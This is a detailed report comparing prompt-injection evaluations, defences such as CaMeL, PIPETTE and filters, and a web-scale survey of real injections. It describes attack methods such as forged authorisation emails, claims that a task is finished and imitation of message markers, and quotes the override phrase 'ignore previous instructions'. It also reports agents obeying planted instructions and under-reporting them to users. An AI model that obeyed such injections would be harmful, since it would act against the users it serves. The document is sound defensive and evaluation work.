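The requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in 23.7% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A company worried about payments or deleted files needs the rate of harmful action, because the damage is done even if the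 agent mentions it.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the reply and decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the contest. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers excluded four from a trial round. About 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 produced at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

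The ranking is more reliable than the rates, because the contest hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of participants. But people chose freely which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. Most models also ran with thinking switched off, although thinking seemed to help the one model the researchers tested both ways. All the models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

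Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know as much about the conversation as the participants did. This reasoning accounts for the participants' knowledge but overlooks the possibility of more skilled attackers. OpenAI ran GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained with machine learning, on an internal copy of the contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). OpenAI built both the attacker and the copy, so independent replication would be useful, but a gap this large suggests that the human results are not an upper bound.

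The contest also gave the attacker only one turn. More turns can help a lot, at least in jailbreaking. VentureBeat reports that in a test by the firm Promptfoo, the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker had several turns.

### Fixed attack sets

A contest is expensive to repeat for every new model, so testers save attacks and rerun them, which is called a *fixed* or *static* test. A well-known example is AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 with 97 tasks for agents that use tools. Anyone can run it, which makes it convenient for comparing two systems under equal conditions. VentureBeat cites results from Meta, whose filters cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. That figure measures Meta's filters on a known benchmark and is weak evidence of how a Meta model would do in a customer's browser. AgentDojo also doesn't cover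 coding or computer use, and doesn't require the attack to stay hidden.

The difficulty of a fixed test depends on where its attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and ran them against all the models. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% in the contest to 45% on the selected attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. The rates rose because the researchers had removed the failed attempts, which made up most of the contest, not because the models had become weaker.

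Measured success also depends on which model an attack first worked on. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test built mainly from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

Fixed sets also become outdated quickly. ART grew out of a contest in spring 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. In November 2025, Anthropic still used ART to show that Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than its competitors. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests for the same reason.

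A near-perfect score on an old attack set can mean that a model has become more robust in general, or just that it has learned to resist the attacks in that set. Gray Swan gives AI companies the successful attacks on their own models to help them improve those models, so later models may train on attacks much like those in the test.

Anthropic now uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection (IPI). It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. It is harder than ART, but it is also a fixed set and will become outdated in the same way.

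### Adaptive attackers

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Tests with adaptive attackers more closely resemble what a determined criminal would do. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Testers use the word "adaptive" loosely. Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves through search, machine learning and human advice. In the computer-use test, Shade trained directly on the test scenarios. In the coding test for Opus 5, it trained on the test scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran the trained attacker against Opus 5. Because the attacker had not adapted to Opus 5, the 0.56% success rate may understate what it could have achieved with more training.

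However, a real attacker seldom gets 200 attempts at a copy of the victim's exact set-up, and repeated failures may attract attention. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests. The rates measure how often a well-informed attacker with plenty of time succeeds, and they don't predict how many of a company's agents will be compromised in a year.

Live bounties avoid the problem of old attacks by paying outsiders for successful attacks on the current model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic ran a week-long bounty on Opus 4.8. Anthropic was still setting up the next one when it published the card for Opus 5.

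### The developers' figures

On the Gray Swan IPI set, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna had rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have extra safeguards, so this part of the set-up doesn't favour Claude.

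*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that an attack was ten times as likely to succeed on Sol as on Opus 5. That ratio is correct for 15 attempts. For a single attempt, the success rates are 3.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of about 15, and with enough attempts the two models' rates would probably get closer. Because the ratio changes with the number of attempts, that number should be reported with it, just as it should be with the rates.

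Anthropic's results for its own models show how much the ranking depends on the test. The table gives attack success rates with thinking on and no extra safeguards. The last three columns give the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the scenarios with at least one success.

| Model | Gray Swan IPI, within 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
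|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

Sonnet 5 has the worst result of the four on the Gray Swan set and the best in the browser. Mythos 5 looks excellent in coding, but attackers hijacked it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Turning on thinking for Opus 4.8 lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A buyer who looked only at an average, or only at the results a vendor chose to advertise, could pick the wrong model for the job.

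The coding and browsing rates for Opus 5 also aren't directly comparable, so the roughly sevenfold gap between them doesn't mean that browsing is seven times as dangerous. The coding attacks came from a program trained on older models, and the browser attacks came from professional red-teamers. The scenarios, harmful goals and number of attempts also differ. Comparing two kinds of work would require keeping the attacker and the number of attempts the same. Comparing models within one column is safer.

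The contest used the same scoring method for three kinds of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.13% on computer use and 2.51% on coding. This order did not hold for every model, and the coding scenarios used material from real coding sessions, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training.

Attack rates are also hard to compare over time when the tests change. Anthropic earlier reported a browser rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, but it replaced the test before reporting the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so the increase within half a year is not evidence of a sharp decline in security. The old test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment and counted only the attacks that the model came across. It also used a language model as judge, which could record successes that had not happened. The new test uses attacks by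 professionals, ensures that the model always sees them, and checks the outcome with a program. VentureBeat reports that the rate on the new test fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

Figures measured with safeguards also need careful comparison. VentureBeat gives 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser, taken from that model's May card. The later card for Opus 5 gives 0.08% for Opus 4.8, or one successful attempt in 1,290. The 0.08% figure is for *auto mode*, Anthropic's strongest set of protections, which checks incoming text for injections and blocks dangerous tool calls. A difference in safeguards may explain the discrepancy, but the later card doesn't discuss it. VentureBeat notes that these safeguards don't come with Anthropic's API, so neither figure applies to companies that use the model that way.

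### GPT-6 Astra and other vendors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two different results for indirect injection. In OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over individual queries, so 0.21% succeeded. On a Gray Swan set, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts. Part of the gap comes from the units, since a 0.21% success rate per query becomes about 3% over 15 attempts under the formula. The rest must come from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

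Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, although both come from Gray Swan. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, which included material from a second contest round, and tested Astra with its safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 27.0% on this set and 20.0% on the one Anthropic used, so the larger set is probably harder. The safest comparison is the one OpenAI makes within its own test, where Astra's rate is less than a third of Sol's.

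Other disclosures are even harder to compare. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Higher is better on this score, unlike an attack success rate. VentureBeat found no published injection rate for Google's Gemini 3, only a description of stronger resistance. Even one company's results can vary with the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attacker typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content. A vendor that reports only the chat figure therefore gives little information about the risk to agents that read email.

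### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is very good, but 129 scenarios are too few to support that headline.

Suppose the same attackers could succeed in a share *q* of all scenarios of this kind. The chance of seeing no success in 129 randomly chosen scenarios is (1 − *q*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when *q* is 2.3%. So the test supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 2.3% of such scenarios are vulnerable. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same limit.

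The limit is based on the 129 scenarios because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent evidence, as the computer-use results show. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a limit of 0.23% per attempt. Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks with thinking switched off, but it used the same 129 scenarios, so this result doesn't double the sample. The improvement over Opus 4.8 with auto mode is also too small to mean much, because it rests on one successful attempt.

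The 2.3% limit also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet. Anthropic selected them, and no formula can correct for kinds of attack that the selection left out. The scenarios are also not independent, because a newly discovered attack may work in many of them, which could turn zero successes into dozens. In the public contest, one family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

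The result applies only to the model with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off. Anthropic points out that its Cowork product never runs without any protection, but a user who leaves auto mode off has fewer layers of protection than the test had.

In November 2025, none of Shade's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking in the computer-use test, which allowed 200 attempts per scenario and used no safeguards. The other percentages in that test are consistent with a set of 14 scenarios, and zero successes in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks, and by the time it published the card for Opus 5, Shade was succeeding against Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 scenarios. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether Shade had improved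 or Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to these attacks than Opus 4.5.

A success rate of zero can also come from many attempts at a single target. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his test assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. This is strong evidence that the assistant could resist these participants, but it covers only one scenario, so the result may not hold for assistants with other tools or instructions. Willison was impressed, but he advises against using a model where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

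## Defences against prompt injection

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, add a filter that checks its input for injections, or design the agent so that it can do little harm even if the model follows an injected instruction. Each approach has a drawback, usually that the agent no longer completes some tasks.

### Twelve defences that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks. They report that all 12 failed against adaptive attackers. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

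The original papers had mostly used fixed attack sets, or automated attacks not tuned to the defence. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack method most likely to work against each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together succeeded every time.

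The rates are not comparable across defences because the benchmarks differed. The attackers also had advantages that real attackers often lack. In the tests of filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict.

The 12 defences included trained models, filters and special prompts such as spotlighting, but no design that limits what a deceived agent can do. Five of the paper's authors had also worked on CaMeL, a design of that kind, so its absence from the list doesn't mean it withstood the same attacks.

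### Training on simulated attacks

Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, is a model trained to resist injections. It receives outside text in a separate message with its own role marker. Each training example contains a user's task, data with a second task planted in it, and an answer to each task. Training makes the model more likely to give the answer to the user's task and less likely to give the other. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time.

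Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, blame two weaknesses in the training. The planted tasks came from a simple template, so the model was never trained on strong attacks. The training method, *direct preference optimisation*, also keeps the new model close to the original one. This normally preserves the model's abilities, but the original model follows injected instructions, so staying close to it weakens the defence.

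Chen and colleagues therefore chose a different model to stay close to, an ideal one that responds to an injected input as the original would respond to the same input without the injection:

π_ideal(*y* | *x*_injected) = π_original(*y* | *x*_clean)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to input *x*. Nobody has the ideal model, but the researchers added the injections to the training inputs themselves, so they can get the probabilities they need by running the original model on the clean version of each input.

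SecPO also trained its model on stronger attacks, keeping the best of 240 attempts by an automated attacker. An attacker with 800 attempts per task then succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The attack came from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which shares an author with SecPO. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of general ability. This is strong evidence that training can help against adaptive attackers, though it did not stop every attack.

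Training can also have side effects that a test of attack success misses. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email assistant messages that said an automatic reply would be fine, although the user had asked only for a summary. The Llama model without SecAlign training replied in 49.8% of cases, and the SecAlign version replied in 85.1%. In another test, both models refused to act on planted instructions, but the SecAlign version reported only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the model without that training.

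### The PIPETTE study

In *adversarial training*, developers train a model to resist attacks. They often collect these attacks by red-teaming their own model and keeping every attack that works. It seems natural that collecting more of these attacks would produce a safer model.

He, Wang and colleagues found otherwise in *PIPETTE* (November 2026). They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and yielded 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 of 40.

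He and colleagues deliberately chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model, so the results don't estimate how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but in every comparison except the first, the two copies differed by only one or two tasks. The study therefore better supports the claim that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer model than the claim that it makes a model worse.

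He and colleagues think the automated attackers kept reusing the same techniques. Once an attacker finds one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety but measure only differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that their tool could score as varied by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist a few techniques and remain vulnerable to others.

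To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained attacks from an unseen set. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

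Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the automated attacker a bonus for new techniques:

bonus = *S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the grade for how fully known techniques explain the attack. A reworded copy of an old attack has an *E* near 1 and gets almost no bonus. With this bonus, the attacker's score on the unseen set rose to about 0.60. The attacker collected 8,299 successful attacks, more than either of the other tools. The same reinforcement learning, run on these attacks, produced a model that was hijacked in 8 of the 40 tasks. So a large collection of attacks does no harm if the attacks are varied.

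Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, says that when a vendor advertises that it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many of those attacks were really different.

Adversarial training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. The usual reward is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without obeying the injection and 0 otherwise, so an agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the task scores the same as one that obeys. Training on copied answers can be worse. It made the model Llama-8B harder to hijack than reinforcement learning did, but cut the share of ordinary tasks the model finished from 40% to about 16%.

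The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned tool call serves the user's request. The training grades individual tokens as well as the final result. Qwen3-4B then finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training. On three other models, automated attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

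Those attackers used a small model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot. Against one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker had that knowledge. No one has yet independently tested PIPETTE against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Filters

A filter is usually a small language model that classifies incoming text as safe or as an injection. Filters are popular because developers can add one without changing the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and their attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

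A filter that catches an attack may still prevent the agent from finishing the user's task. He et al. tested PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, against a fixed attack that imitates the markers between messages. PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks, compared with 31.90% under the same attack without any defence.

With the filter on, the agent finished 63.92% of tasks when nobody attacked it, so this loss comes from how the filter responds to attacks. When it finds an injection, it discards the whole tool result. If someone posts a hostile comment on a page, the agent loses the rest of the page too, including the information the user wanted. An attacker can therefore trigger the filter deliberately to stop the agent from working.

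*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reviews 41 papers on defences and finds none that protects against attacks meant to stop an agent from working. Only 6 of the 41 defences could narrow the location of an injection down to a single passage or less. More precise filters would let the agent keep the harmless part of a document.

Some attacks contain nothing that a filter could recognise from the text alone. For example, an email stating that company policy allows the assistant to confirm a contract is harmless if the statement is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed such authority or made a neutral request. Two versions of PromptGuard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The filters were given the emails without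 the user's request, which made the test harder, but filters often work under the same restriction.

MELON, another of the 12 defences, detects injections from the agent's behaviour instead of their wording. It runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the data, not the user. In a test by Wang and colleagues, MELON nearly doubled the time per task.

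### CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which assumes that any model reading outside text may be deceived. It divides the work between two models and enforces the division with ordinary software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classifies it as a form of the *dual LLM* pattern, in which the model that can use tools never reads untrusted text.

Take the employee who wants the assistant to answer Priya's question about refunds. A *privileged* model sees only this request and writes a short program, which might look like this:

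```
message  = latest_email(sender = "Priya")
question = extract(message, "her question about refunds")
policy   = search_files("refund policy")
answer   = draft_reply(question, policy)
send_email(to = message.sender, body = answer)
```

At this point, no model has read Priya's email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line requires reading the email, the interpreter calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model returns the question from the email, and the interpreter stores it as `question`. If the email also contains an order to forward ten invoices, the order may influence the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and no line of the program forwards invoices.

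A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from changing the values the plan uses. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the policy to whatever address the email gives. Anyone who could write or alter the email could then choose the recipient.

CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from and who may receive it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's rules. If the policy document is for employees only and the address came from an outside email, the interpreter can block the message or ask the employee to approve it.

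*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a *sandbox*, which restricts a program's access to the network and files. A sandbox can only allow or block all email, while CaMeL can decide whether to allow each email by checking where its contents came from.

He et al. compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns are averages over five fixed attacks.

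| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Spotlighting | 29.14% | 43.33% | 57.73% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| MELON | 3.86% | 37.67% | 54.64% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

CaMeL reduced successful attacks by about 95%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by four percentage points. PIPETTE did better on every measure, but its developers ran the comparison, and tests with fixed attacks favour trained models. Such tests also can't show CaMeL's main advantage, which is that its restrictions hold however persuasive the attacker's text is. The comparison also used a very small model. CaMeL needs a model that writes correct programs, so it might finish more tasks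 with a larger one.

The protection still has gaps. The plan isn't always final, because the privileged model can write a new one when the program fails with an error. The quarantined model can return a false answer, and Priya might then receive wrong information about refunds through a permitted tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the plans, because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

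### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL doesn't work well when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to install a project by following the instructions in its README file. The privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the file, which CaMeL doesn't allow. If the agent chose its tools based on the file, an attacker could control that choice by editing the file.

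According to Wang and colleagues, 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed can't handle *context-dependent* tasks, in which the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. The usual tests don't reveal this because, in all five benchmarks the review examined, including AgentDojo, the user's request already specifies what to do. A defence can therefore do well on them by suppressing outside content, even though an agent in real use would need that content to choose its next step.

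Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark to measure the loss. In its tasks, the agent must choose a tool the user has named, copy a value from a document, decide between two actions based on what it finds, do a calculation, or follow instructions in a file the user trusts. The attacks are part of the same material and may, for example, change an account number or falsify the fact a decision depends on.

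One study tested eight defences. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool. But with Progent in place, the agent finished fewer than 30% of its tasks even without an attack. Neither Progent nor MELON helped much against a changed account number or a falsified fact, because the resulting tool call looked legitimate. Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's request, tripled the running time.

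All these tests used GPT-4o mini, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current agents. CaMeL was not among the eight, so the claim that it can't do these tasks rests on an analysis of its design. That analysis is convincing for tasks like the README example, but it doesn't show how many tasks a company would lose.

The trained models have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues exclude tasks in which the agent should follow instructions found in data, and PIPETTE trains the agent to accept facts from data but not new goals. The models' good results on ordinary tasks therefore don't show how well they would follow instructions in a README.

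*ARGUS* (2026) offers another benchmark with context-dependent tasks and combines security and usefulness in one score:

score = (1 − attack success rate) × share of tasks finished without an attack

This score is more useful than attack success alone because a defence that refuses everything scores zero. But it leaves out work lost during an attack. The figures in the table above give PromptGuard and CaMeL the same score, 0.57, although the agent finished 25.52% of tasks under attack with PromptGuard and 37.05% with CaMeL. A buyer should therefore ask for all three figures.

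### Confirmation prompts

A system can require the user's approval when it can't determine whether an action is legitimate. Ten of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' review depend on people to approve actions or to write rules in advance. The review doesn't establish how much of this work users are willing and able to do.

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it shows the whole action and the user is the one who answers it, as the cases of Cursor and Claude for Chrome demonstrated.

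Users may be unable to answer a confirmation prompt even when it is complete and accurate. For example, a prompt may say that the assistant will pay a travel refund because the department head approved it, and the employee reading it may not know whether that is true. Frequent prompts are also a problem, because people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day have little reason to read the next prompt carefully. A system like CaMeL can prompt users less often, since it needs an answer only when an action breaks a rule.

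Users can also state limits before the work starts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads containing a request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The test had no attacker, and the model could ignore the stated limit. The harness can enforce the limit by holding every outside message until the user approves it.

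### Training or permissions

Researchers disagree about which of these defences to rely on most. One argument for training is that its results have improved quickly. Meta-SecAlign failed almost completely against adaptive attackers in 2025, but a year later Chen and colleagues had a model that withstood 800 attempts per task on more than 90% of tasks. They report that it is as secure as GPT-5.5, a far larger model with several defences of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published better scores for their newest models. With a trained model, developers don't need to write rules for each tool, and the model can resist harmful requests that the permissions would allow. If the remaining risk is small enough, a company may reasonably accept it, as it accepts that some phishing emails will fool its employees.

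The opposing argument is that attackers can try again, so even a very low success rate is too high. An attack that works once in a thousand emails would hijack about a hundred assistants if the attacker sent it to 100,000 of them. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence robust if any adaptive attack beats it, and a success rate of 8.8% fails that standard. Willison's advice to keep models away from actions that would do irreversible damage follows the same reasoning. On this view, systems must rely mainly on permissions, because these still apply after the model has been deceived.

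Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think both sides rely too much on separating instructions from data. In each of 150 scenarios, their automated attacker wrote up to 45 emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The emails contained invented evidence that the user had authorised a reply. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

They also argue mathematically that some of these errors are unavoidable. If an email with a genuine approval and one with a forged approval look identical to the agent, it must act on each with the same probability *p*. It then wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly obeys the forged one with probability *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious lowers the second only by raising the first by the same amount.

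The argument applies to permissions as well as training, since a rule that blocks every such request also blocks the genuine ones. But it holds only if the agent cannot tell the two emails apart. If the harness can look up the approval in the company's records, the forgery fails and the genuine request goes through. The proof doesn't show how often such a check is impossible, which depends on the company and the task.

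How much a company can rely on training depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. It can rely on training heavily for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to read and send, because the person can easily delete a bad draft. An agent that pays invoices needs limits that no text can change, such as a maximum amount and a list of approved payees that the harness checks before each payment.

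## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works, but not how often anyone tries one. To learn that, researchers search public web pages for injected instructions, and security companies read criminal forums and look through the data their products collect. They have found thousands of real injections. Most are pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site's content, and very few are meant to steal anything.

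### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues carried out the most detailed search, which covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected phrases that earlier studies and security blogs associate with injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped key words for alternatives ("commands" for "instructions", for example) until they had 3,963 phrases. An algorithm that looks for all the phrases in a single pass made it feasible to search 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers). Common Crawl can miss servers that no other page links to, so they also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for reachable machines.

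Together the searches produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers had to decide whether each match was an instruction to an AI system or only text about such instructions. They sorted similar matches into groups, labelled many of the groups as a whole and read the unclear cases one by one. They confirmed 15,387. The *precision* of the phrase search, meaning the share of its matches that were real injections, was therefore

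15,387 / 31,206 ≈ 49%

The search did worse than that on ordinary page text. The reviewers accepted all 7,887 matches in *HTTP headers*, lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. They reasoned that such a phrase has no normal use there. Everywhere else, they confirmed 7,500 of 23,319 matches, or 32%.

To estimate how common injections are, Khodayari and colleagues used only the Common Crawl data, because they had queried the other two services specifically for injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. An agent's chance of encountering one may not match this rate, because agents don't browse at random and the injections are very unevenly spread. All 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts. Injections are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, although rates are elevated on some popular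 job boards and shops.

The true number is higher, because the search can only find wordings on its list. Precision doesn't measure how many injections the search missed, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Why so many matches are false alarms

People who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani points out that any detection rule built on such phrases will also flag blog posts, product documentation and threat reports. When Google scanned Common Crawl, most of the matches from a simple search were also harmless, many of them in research papers and teaching material.

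The rarity of real injections makes this worse. A filter that wrongly flags only one page in 10,000 would raise 120,000 false alarms over 1.2 billion pages, about twelve for every page on which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed an injection. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

A human reader can usually tell from context whether an instruction is an attack. An instruction in invisible text is suspicious, while the same sentence in a box labelled "example" is probably a quotation. Even text addressed to an AI system can be innocent. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

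Google used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage belonged to the document around it, and people then reviewed the results. This saves a great deal of reading, but the injected text may influence the model that processes it. Khodayari and colleagues give this risk as one reason to be cautious about detectors that use language models.

### What the injected text is for

Site operators placed 78% of the 15,387 injections, close to their share in the Common Crawl part alone. So the typical author is a site owner addressing any machine that reads the site, not an intruder who has slipped text into someone else's page.

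Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system that reads the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
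| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

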